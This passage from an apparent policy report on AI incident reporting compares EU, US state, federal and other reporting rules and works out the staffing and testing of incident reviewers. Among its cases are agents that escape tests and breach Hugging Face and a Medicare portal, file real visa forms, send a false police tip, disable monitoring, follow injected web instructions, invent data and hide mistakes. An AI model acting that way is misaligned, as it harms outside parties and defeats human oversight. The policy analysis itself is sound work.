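| Analyst | Likely causes, and what to ask the reporter | Five years in the relevant specialty | Course in investigation; five supervised analyses | Two examiners, one from outside, question her on two of her analyses | At least six analyses a year, with an examiner checking one |
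| Person who closes reports | Closure, with a written reason | Already qualified as a screener or analyst | Decides 20 old cases without seeing the original decisions | Oral board that her own manager does not chair | Outside reader checks a sample of closed reports each year |
| Deputy | Same as the person covered | Same as the person covered | Same as the person covered | Same as the person covered | As above, plus five working days in the role each quarter |

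Managers will want to weaken the deputy's row in particular, because it doubles the training bill to cover someone who may work only a few weeks a year. If the group can't afford it, the deputy should have narrower powers. He could mark reports as urgent and call for help, but leave all reports open until the reviewer returns.

### Setting a pass mark

If the group tests its screeners with 80 old reports, 20 serious and 60 ordinary, and uses the NRC's 70% pass mark for written examinations, a candidate who calls every report ordinary will pass with 75% despite missing every serious one.

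The test therefore needs two limits, one on the share of serious reports that the candidate misses and one on the share of ordinary reports that she wrongly marks as serious. Without the second, a candidate could pass by marking everything as serious. If the group has the capacity to look needlessly into 15% of its ordinary reports, the second limit is nine out of 60.

Suppose the group allows candidates to miss up to 10% of the serious reports. It wants to pass reviewers whose true miss rate is 5% and fail those whose true miss rate is 20%. The table gives the chance that each kind of reviewer will pass, assuming every report is equally hard.

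| True miss rate | 20 serious reports, at most 2 missed | 60 serious reports, at most 6 missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 97% |
| 10% | 68% | 61% |
| 20% | 21% | 3% |

On a test with 20 serious reports, one weak reviewer in five passes by luck. If candidates can take the test three times, with new reports each time, a weak reviewer has a 50% chance of passing at least once. With 60 serious reports, that chance falls to about 9%. Even the larger test can't reliably judge a reviewer whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit, and she will pass slightly more often than she fails.

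An individual score is just as uncertain. A candidate who misses two of 20 serious reports could plausibly have a true miss rate between about 1% and 32%. If she misses six of 60, the range narrows to between about 4% and 21%. The group should not rank its reviewers by these scores or treat a one-report difference as meaningful.

A test with 60 serious and 60 ordinary reports would take 20 hours at ten minutes per report. The group could spread it out by giving each new screener 20 serious reports before she starts, 20 more after six months and 20 after a year, each time mixed with ordinary ones. Until she has finished all three rounds, a qualified colleague would read everything she rejects. The group should fix this schedule in advance, so that nobody stops testing her after a lucky result.

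Hindsight can also bias the test's answers, so three experienced readers who don't know the outcome should judge each report separately. They should drop a report from the test if they can't agree on what a good screener would have done with the information available at the time.

Even a well-made test will probably overstate how well candidates will screen real reports. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Looking at pictures differs from reading reports, but a screener who knows that a test is full of serious cases will probably read more carefully than she does at work. The group can measure the difference by adding a few reports it knows are serious to her normal work and comparing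 her miss rate on them with her miss rate on the test.

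## Where AI incident reports go at the end of 2026

Some companies that build AI systems now have a legal duty to report incidents, as nuclear plants and device manufacturers do. The new laws are detailed about what a company must report and how fast, but much less detailed about who will read the reports, how many readers there should be and what those readers need to know.

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a security test at OpenAI escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI notified the EU. Officials in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The outcomes could differ because each law defines an incident differently.

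### Two duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and another for AI systems that do sensitive work, such as ranking job applicants. So far only the first duty has much practical effect.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

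- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Because "undue delay" is open to dispute, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, adds deadlines for the first report. The deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

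| Event involving the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Meta must still obey Article 55, though it has more room to argue about how fast it must report.

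The AI Office receives the reports. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff in total, including people who write guidance and promote European AI companies. Neither Article 55 nor the code specifies how many people must read the reports or what experience they need. The Act also creates a scientific panel of experts, who must have current expertise in AI and be independent of AI developers. The panel advises the office and can alert it to a dangerous model, but the Act doesn't require the panel to screen incoming reports.

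Since November 2025 the AI Office has also run a web tool for people who work at AI companies and want to report a breach of the Act. They can stay anonymous and still answer the office's questions through a secure mailbox. This removes one of the main drawbacks of anonymous reports, but only if the sender keeps checking the mailbox.

The second duty, in Article 73, falls on companies that supply high-risk systems. They must report serious incidents to the authority in the country where the incident happened, normally within 15 days, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company may send an incomplete report first. Before it has told the authority, it must not change the system in a way that could hide the cause.

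This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, came into force. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for most uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until those dates, Article 73 applies to very little.

The Act is more specific about the national authorities than about the AI Office. Under Article 70, each national authority must have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety. But the article doesn't require the staff with this expertise to screen incident reports, so a country could comply by employing five specialists who never read one.

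### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, whose training takes more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

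1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The law defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
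4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception that a test was designed to provoke does not count.

The first three apply only when there are casualties or enormous damage. Only the fourth could cover a warning sign, and a developer's lawyers can dispute both of its conditions. By comparison, the NRC's list of reportable events includes many that harmed nobody.

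The Office of Emergency Services is best known for handling earthquakes and wildfires, but it also houses the state's cybersecurity centre. The law requires it to review every report that a developer sends. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, but the office can choose whether to review those reports. It could therefore decline to review a report from a company whose computers an AI agent has attacked. The law doesn't set a minimum number of reviewers or require them to have any qualifications.

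From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of the reports without identifying the companies. If the summary includes a count, outsiders can see whether the threshold results in any reports.

SB 53 also requires large developers to have an internal channel where employees can report dangers anonymously, and to send each person who reports a monthly update on the investigation. Few channels in other industries promise feedback that often.

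New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise regulates banks and insurers. The amended law closely follows California's approach, so New York will probably receive reports of the same small set of events, but sooner.

Both states require the developers of the largest models to report incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, responded to New York's rules by pointing to harm from smaller models that anyone can download. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer might never know, and the person running it would be unlikely to report it to the state.

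### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

The US federal government has demanded incident reports but has not yet made a rule requiring them. In October 2026 President Trump set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) After Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed visa applications on a live government website, the task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

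The task force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, Clayton said that the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). This suggests that the earlier demand was not binding.

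Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair of the task force, is responsible for building a reporting system. Companies would use it to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems. On 12 November he described progress on national reporting standards, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. On 3 December officials and six companies agreed that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House statement, as CNA (2026) reported it, gave no date for the reporting system. If the task force's 120 days run from its first meeting, its recommendations are due by 12 February 2027.

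Officials at the November meeting also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Such protection would encourage victims to report, but CNA's account doesn't mention extending it to AI developers, who have a similar worry. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed and when the engineers knew, which is the information a plaintiff or prosecutor would want.

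A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

For now, a company can report an AI incident to the federal government in two ways. The first, if somebody's computers were attacked, is to report it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agency revised its form in November to cut duplicate questions and help its analysts decide which reports to read first and spot attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*).

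Companies can also report voluntarily to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, and to a similar centre at the National Security Agency (NSA). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the government's advice, which is to meet any legal duties first and then explain what the agent did without permission and why, because a list of compromised computers is not enough. The summary gives no deadline in hours or days.

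CAISSI is a small centre that also tests new models, which limits the time its staff have for incident reports. Its independence is also in some doubt because, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office. That could get an urgent report to a decision-maker faster, but a company in a dispute with the White House may hesitate to describe its worst mistakes to CAISSI.

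### What the October definitions cover

The advice on voluntary reports comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. It contains a pair of definitions that are the federal government's most useful contribution so far.

A **control incident** happens when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, and those actions compromise the rules or security measures that limit their task or keep humans in charge. It counts even if nobody outside the company notices or suffers. A **control near miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

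Anthropic's visa case illustrates the first definition. The company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. Between May and August, Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The applications caused little or no harm, but the model had left its assigned task and acted on a live government system, so this looks like a control incident.

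Five months earlier, Raunak and Cihon (2026), both NIST staff, had proposed a different division in *AI Incident Management*. They separated attacks on AI systems from "AI-induced" incidents, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm. The table applies both schemes to five cases, all invented except the second, which is the visa case.

| Event | October 2026 definitions | May 2026 proposal |
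|---|---|---|
| Before a test, an engineer finds that a supposedly isolated machine can reach the internet | Near miss | Neither, since there was no harm or attack |
| A model files practice forms on a live government website | Control incident | Probably neither, since the harm was slight |
| An agent disables its own monitoring, and the company stops it within a minute | Control incident | Neither |
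| A hacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads it leaks files | Outside the definition, because the agent followed an adversary's instructions | Attack on an AI system |
| A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose and she falls ill | Neither, unless it broke a control | AI-induced incident |

The October scheme catches early warnings that the May scheme would have missed, but leaves out most of the harm that ordinary users might suffer. NIST plans to cover some of that harm. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST may split its main incident-response guide into one part on cybersecurity and another on misuse and malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists sharing incident information as future work. A company that builds its forms around the October wording should therefore expect to revise them.

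The weak point in the definition of a control incident is the word "significant". The agencies leave a common severity score to future work and advise each company to set its own criteria for now. One company might log every attempt to open a forbidden file while another logs only successful escapes, so CAISSI could not sensibly compare their totals.

The practices also advise companies to open a channel for reports from outsiders whom their agents have affected, but this advice is one sentence long and leaves each company to decide who answers. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga complains that the document mainly addresses organisations that train or test agents and leaves out those the agents hit. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about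 half of which reached an outside party. He has a commercial interest in this argument because Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, but agents did hit both Hugging Face and Services Australia.

### Australia, Singapore and the meaning of "immediately"

The Australian government ordered a rapid review after an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal. It has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It published the recommendations in November but withheld the full report, apparently for national security reasons.

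The government plans to create an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents. It has not yet specified how many hours "rapidly" means. The review also suggested a criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. Such an offence might make companies more careful, but it would also give their lawyers a reason to delay a report or leave out details, since the report could later be used as evidence.

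Most of these plans lack clear capability requirements for the people who investigate serious AI incidents. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government to set such requirements, and its chief executive asked where those people were in the plan.

On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Singapore has not passed a law requiring this. OpenAI agreed to the request two days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, but did not commit to a deadline. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI contacts the affected organisation as soon as it is confident that it has found an incident.

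The promise therefore depends on when OpenAI becomes confident. Lehane had a fair point about the difficulty. OpenAI was searching 50 petabytes of old data, with software flagging material for people to check, and he said some governments want a deep analysis while others want to know at once. He favoured common international rules and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a time limit.

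Even a strict reporting deadline may do little if it runs from when the company discovers the incident. On 18 July, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic took 72 days to detect this, then told the police less than two weeks later. It could have met a 15-day deadline like California's even though the police waited about eleven weeks. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the incident, when no notification rule could have helped. Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model, according to the TechRadar article.

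### Channels outside government

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI. Editors decide whether a submission describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. By September 2026, incident numbers had reached 1,697. Each incident's page names its editors, while most government channels reveal less about who reads their reports. Critics can look up the editors' backgrounds, but being named does not show that an editor can judge a failure inside a company's test environment.

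Most entries are based on news stories and other published documents, so the database records what is already public. Its editors also interpret "AI incident" broadly. Two of the newest entries in September concerned police officers who misused licence-plate readers, and the news story behind one of them was almost four years old. This breadth is useful to historians and people who study patterns, but the database is poorly suited to a hospital or software company that needs a warning this week.

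ECRI, an American non-profit that studies the safety of medical technology, runs a network for reports about clinical AI. It has handled hospitals' reports about equipment for decades and can compare a problem at one hospital with similar ones elsewhere. Under a 2005 federal law, material that a hospital prepares for a listed patient safety organisation, such as the one ECRI runs, generally cannot be used in lawsuits. If the software counts as a medical device, a report to ECRI does not replace those the FDA requires.

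AI companies also exchange warnings with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is the AI industry's nearest equivalent to the nuclear industry's INPO, but it is much younger and, unlike INPO, has no programme of visits to check what members do with a warning. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates this continuous exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a designated authority, so a developer can share warnings freely with other companies without ever reporting an incident to an authority.

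In September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting "misalignment", meaning cases in which a model's goals or actions depart from what people intended. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes it as a framework for users. OpenAI launched it with six cases from its own development work over the previous six months, in which agents had invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission or hidden their mistakes. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these cases, since outsiders had little chance of finding them. But a company that receives reports about its own models also decides which ones matter. Babcock & Wilcox faced the same conflict of interest when its engineers questioned its advice to plants.

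### Reporters, receivers and readers

In the last column, "none" means that the law or framework does not specify how many people must read a report or what qualifications they need. The organisation may still have internal rules.

| Channel | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Receiver | Requirements for readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the code | AI Office | None |
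| EU, Article 73 (mostly postponed) | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority | Enough staff, with expertise in listed fields |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Left to the department |
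| US voluntary practices | Organisations that train or test advanced agents | Control incidents and near misses | No fixed limit | CAISSI and the NSA | None |
| US task force's system | AI developers | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | Undecided | Federal government | Undecided |
| Australia (planned) | AI companies | Cybersecurity incidents | "Rapidly" | Government | Undecided |
| Singapore's request | Major AI companies | AI incidents | "Immediately" | Government | None |
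| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Harms and near harms | None | Editors | Editors named on each page |
| ECRI | Hospitals | Problems with clinical AI | Voluntary | ECRI | Left to ECRI |
| OpenAI's framework | Users, and OpenAI itself | Misaligned behaviour | Voluntary | OpenAI | Left to OpenAI |

Nobody in this table has to show, as an NRC inspector must, that they can recognise a serious case. The AI Office or California may well have excellent people, but the law sets no examination, minimum experience or job description for a company to go by when deciding how much to tell them.

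### The Hugging Face breach as a test

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and on 20 July OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own.

California's answer is easy to follow for three of its four kinds of incident, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind is harder to rule out. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to make a model deceive its developer. But escaping is different from deceiving, and the state would also have had to find that the behaviour materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Another official could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same wording.

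In the EU, the code's list of deadlines explicitly includes cyberattacks, so a signatory had good reason to report. If OpenAI became aware of its model's involvement on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July. It is less clear whether the Act itself required a report. Its definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks, so someone would have to show serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law. OpenAI did notify the EU, but that doesn't settle whether the Act required it to. The Commission could not fine developers under the Act until 2 August.

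Reporting to the EU had limited consequences for everyone else. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident, or require developers to share the lessons routinely across the industry. Outside investigators examined the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI agreed to it.

The breach was plainly a control incident under the October definitions, because OpenAI had told its agents to hack targets inside a test and they attacked a real company. But the definitions came three months too late for this case, and companies can still ignore them.

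Small changes to the facts would have changed the answers. If the agents had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, California would have required a report within 15 days of discovery. Signatories of the EU code would have had ten days to report, or two if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. If OpenAI's engineers had instead noticed the hole in the test environment before the agents used it, no law in California or the EU would have required a report. In aviation, NASA's database is full of reports about hazards like this one.

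Hugging Face, the victim of the July breach, gave the first public warning about it four days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents. The EU and California both place their mandatory reporting duties on the developer, and OpenAI did not yet know it had an incident to report. Hugging Face could have reported the breach to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office would not have been required to read the report.

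## Designing a channel and its reviewers for AI incidents

Much of what nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals have learned about reporting should work for AI. But their channels depend on a few conditions that don't exist in the AI industry, so anyone designing an AI channel has to know which parts to copy before deciding how many people to hire.

### What carries over

Separating learning from accountability makes sense for AI too. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, healthcare, rail, dams and pesticides. They found that a single system rarely pursues both goals, so a country that wants both may need two systems.

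Reports of near misses are also likely to be useful. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues (2016), which Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows yet whether AI incidents follow the same pattern. If they do, accepting only reports of major harm would reduce a channel's intake from 1,200 reports a year to fewer than 12.

Staffed intake and second readings guard against human failings, which occur whatever technology a report is about. A tired reviewer can skip a line in an AI agent's log as easily as one in a nurse's account.

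### What is different about AI

After an air crash, investigators recover the flight recorders and read them in their own laboratory. When an AI agent misbehaves, most of the evidence is on the developer's computers, and outsiders may not even know whether it exists. Anthropic's models, for example, reached outside systems from tests that should have been offline. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked the company again whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them.

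Reviewers may not be able to reconstruct an AI incident without its logs. An engineer can test a failed pump again, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an account of a government workshop, notes that an AI system may behave differently the next time under similar conditions.

The victim may not know that an AI was involved, or that anything happened. Hugging Face reported the July attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. When an Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, a spam filter caught it before detectives saw it, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The police therefore had nothing to report. But the Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar points out that victims have one advantage, because their system's log is independent of the agent that entered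 it, while the agent's own account is only a claim.

A language model, unlike an infusion pump, can also fail in many sectors at once. A defective model could mislead a hospital, a bank and a court in the same week, and each might tell a different authority. Cybersecurity reporting in the United States is already divided in this way, and Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements at 22 federal agencies. Most people also complain to the seller. In a European Commission survey they cite, 81% of consumers who reported a problem went to the retailer or service provider and only 10% to a government agency. A hospital will probably call its software supplier, which may never tell the company that built the underlying model.

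The FAA's waiver works partly because pilots have licences to lose. AI engineers don't need a licence, so a regulator has no licence suspension to waive. They are more likely to fear their employer, and the employer fears lawsuits and bad publicity. The lack of a licensed profession also makes it harder to recruit reviewers. NASA can hire retired pilots and controllers whose skills the FAA has already tested, but nobody certifies people to read an agent's logs. Many people who can read them work for one of the companies that would be filing the reports, or own shares in it.

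A reporting system modeled on ASRS can still fail to attract companies. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railway companies had joined C3RS, the rail version, and that some left because they thought it ineffective. They doubt AI companies would be keener to join, since these companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

### The main proposals

Wei and Heim offer a framework for choosing a design, without recommending a particular one. It has seven dimensions:

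1. whether the goal is learning or accountability
2. who submits reports and who receives them
3. whether the system covers safety, security or violations of rights
4. how far a risk must have developed, from a hazard through a near miss to actual harm
5. whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
6. whether the reporter is named, confidential or anonymous
7. what the receiver does next, such as sharing the information, publishing it, auditing the company or penalising it

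The list is a good checklist because the choices depend on each other. For example, a designer who chooses learning as the goal but sends reports to a regulator that can issue fines would need to justify that combination.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a more definite plan. It would combine mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from people with relevant knowledge and "citizen" reports from the public and journalists. All of these would go to an independent outside body, which could be a government agency or a professional association, and a separate board would investigate the most serious incidents. Part of Dixon and Frase's evidence comes from healthcare, where they found that voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

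In September 2026 GovAI made seven recommendations for improving EU and US state laws. It said mandatory reporting should cover near misses, as well as what models do during training, testing and internal use. Governments should require independent investigations of serious cases and more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, and they should specify which data developers must keep. Developers should plan how to fix each failure, and someone should check that they do so and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI also recommended trying out safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.

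In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposes a regime limited to extreme threats. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could coordinate an emergency response, demand access to the model and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

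If a developer claims that its model can't help an amateur attack an electricity substation, and then discovers that the model is helping someone do so, its staff don't have to estimate whether the attack "could plausibly" lead to a disaster, because the event contradicts the company's earlier claim. Ortega admits that this gives companies a reason to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency review each case before release. His regime also covers only models available to the public. The Hugging Face breach, the Medicare breach and the visa applications all happened during tests, so none would have counted, although he accepts that companies could write similar cases for internal use.

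### Regulator or independent receiver

These proposals differ most over who should receive the reports. Ortega's regime depends on an agency with the legal power to order companies to make changes. Dixon and Frase put independence first. Wei and Heim would match the receiver to the goal, so mandatory reports would usually go to a regulator and reports meant for learning to a body without legal powers. Another possible receiver is the Frontier Model Forum. Its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the details of how they use the agreement unclear.

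Some evidence suggests that companies behave better when they must report to an authority with the power to act. According to Wei and Heim, Kesari (2023) found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. This finding may not carry over to AI near misses. A company usually can't hide a data breach for long once criminals use the stolen data, but a near miss inside a test may leave traces only in the developer's own files.

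The choice therefore depends largely on who can see the logs. If a regulator's inspectors could search them at any time, mandatory reports could work as they do for nuclear plants. Without that access, an independent receiver has the advantage.

Safe harbour is the other main disagreement. GovAI wants to test it, while the components Ortega lists are all duties and powers. An older proposal, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, also supported safe harbours in a regulatory regime. For a voluntary regime, it suggested something like a bond, in which developers pay up front and gradually get the money back for taking part in good faith.

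A government could run a one-year trial to test whether protecting reports brings in new information. For each protected report, an official would record whether anyone outside the company already knew about the incident or was about to find out. If 60 of 100 reports described incidents that no outsider knew about or was about to discover, the protection would be giving the public information it otherwise wouldn't have. If companies had filed 90 of the 100 after a victim complained, they would be using the safe harbour mainly to protect themselves.

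### A worked design

Suppose a government sets up a national centre for AI incidents that has no power to punish anyone. The centre expects 1,200 reports a year, 60 of them urgent. A report is urgent if an AI agent still has access to somebody's system, if people may soon be hurt, or if an outside organisation needs to act that day. The total of 1,200 is an assumption, and it is far above the roughly 30 cases that AI companies disclosed between July and October because the centre would also receive near misses and reports from the public.

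The centre has three doors:

- **Developers** must telephone or complete a form within 24 hours of realising that their model may have acted outside its task. They send an explanation within 30 days. The centre copies both to the regulator.
- **Employees, contractors and outside testers** can report confidentially. The centre removes their names and doesn't pass their reports to the regulator, except for crimes and immediate dangers.
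- **Everyone else**, including companies that build products on another company's model, can report anything that they suspect an AI did.

All three feed one log, with reporters' names in a separate locked file. The web form asks whether the event is still going on, whether someone could be hurt within a day, and whether an agent has entered or changed a system that its operator doesn't control. A "yes" to any question alerts the duty reviewer at any hour.

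The duty reviewer reads an urgent report within 15 minutes. If she doesn't respond, the system calls a deputy, and 15 minutes later it calls the head of the centre over a different telephone network. Someone must speak to the affected organisation the same day, and a second timer runs until a named person there takes responsibility. Ordinary reports get a first reading within one working day and a second within three.

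Reporting and review are too slow to stop a fast-moving agent. Participants in the workshop that MeriTalk describes warned that automated failures may unfold faster than people can respond. The developer therefore has to shut the agent down automatically and call the centre afterwards.

| Work | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 1,200 reports, 30 minutes each | 600 |
| Second reading | The same | 600 |
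| Urgent response | 60 reports, two people for six hours each | 720 |
| False alarms | 111, three hours each | 333 |
| Full analysis of urgent reports | 60, at 40 hours each | 2,400 |
| Full analysis of other reports | 180, at 12 hours each | 2,160 |
| Check before closure | 240, one hour each | 240 |
| **Total** | | **7,053** |

The number of false alarms assumes that each of two independent readers wrongly marks 5% of the 1,140 ordinary reports as urgent.

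A reviewer has 1,540 working hours a year. If training and meetings take a tenth of them and the centre schedules 80% of the rest, she has about 1,110 hours for reports. The centre then needs 6.4 reviewers, so it should hire seven. Logging reports and replying to reporters, at 45 minutes a report, takes another 900 hours a year, which is enough work for one clerk. Including the head, the centre needs nine staff.

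The time needed for a full analysis is the least certain part of the estimate. If each analysis takes twice as long as assumed, the centre needs 11 reviewers. It should record the hours spent on each analysis from its first day and revise the estimate after six months.

Seven reviewers can also cover nights and weekends, with each on duty one week in seven and serving as deputy in another week. That is a heavy burden, but most nights will be quiet because only about one urgent report a week will arrive outside office hours.

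A single reader who misses 10% of urgent reports would miss six a year. If two readers' mistakes are moderately dependent, both would miss between one and two, so the second reading catches four or five more. It takes 600 hours, and the extra false alarms take about 160 more, which comes to roughly 165 hours for each additional urgent report caught. That seems worthwhile if a missed report could leave an agent inside a hospital's computers. If the readers' mistakes are highly dependent, the figure rises to about 280 hours, which is a good reason to pair people from different backgrounds.

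These sums assume that reports arrive independently, which they wouldn't if a popular model had a fault. If an update to one model produced 200 reports in a week, reading each twice would take 200 hours, and the whole team has at most 245. Reviewers should group reports by model and version from the start, so that one analyst can handle the common fault while others look for reports that don't fit it. The centre could also train a dozen people in other agencies to help screen reports during a surge.

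To close an analysed report, the analyst records that the hazard is gone, that the developer has decided to accept it, or that its status can't be determined. A second qualified person with no ties to the developer must agree. A good way to test a fix, suggested by the federal practices that National Law Review summarises, is to replay the agent's actions and see whether the new controls would have caught them. If the developer misses the date it set for a fix, the centre tells the regulator about the hazard without naming the person who reported it. Each of the other 960 reports closes after two readers agree that it needs no analysis, and an outsider rereads a random 20 of them each year.

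### Qualifying AI incident reviewers

No single profession teaches everything this job needs, so the centre should recruit a mixed team and train its members in what they lack. It might hire two people who have responded to computer break-ins, two who have built or tested AI agents, two accident investigators from aviation or medicine and one person from a regulator. Each needs at least five years' experience in their own field. The centre also keeps a list of specialists in hospitals, power grids and banks whom it can call and pay by the day. The specialists advise the reviewers, who make the decisions.

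Whatever their background, all seven must pass the same tests.

| Subject | What a reviewer must be able to do | Test |
|---|---|---|
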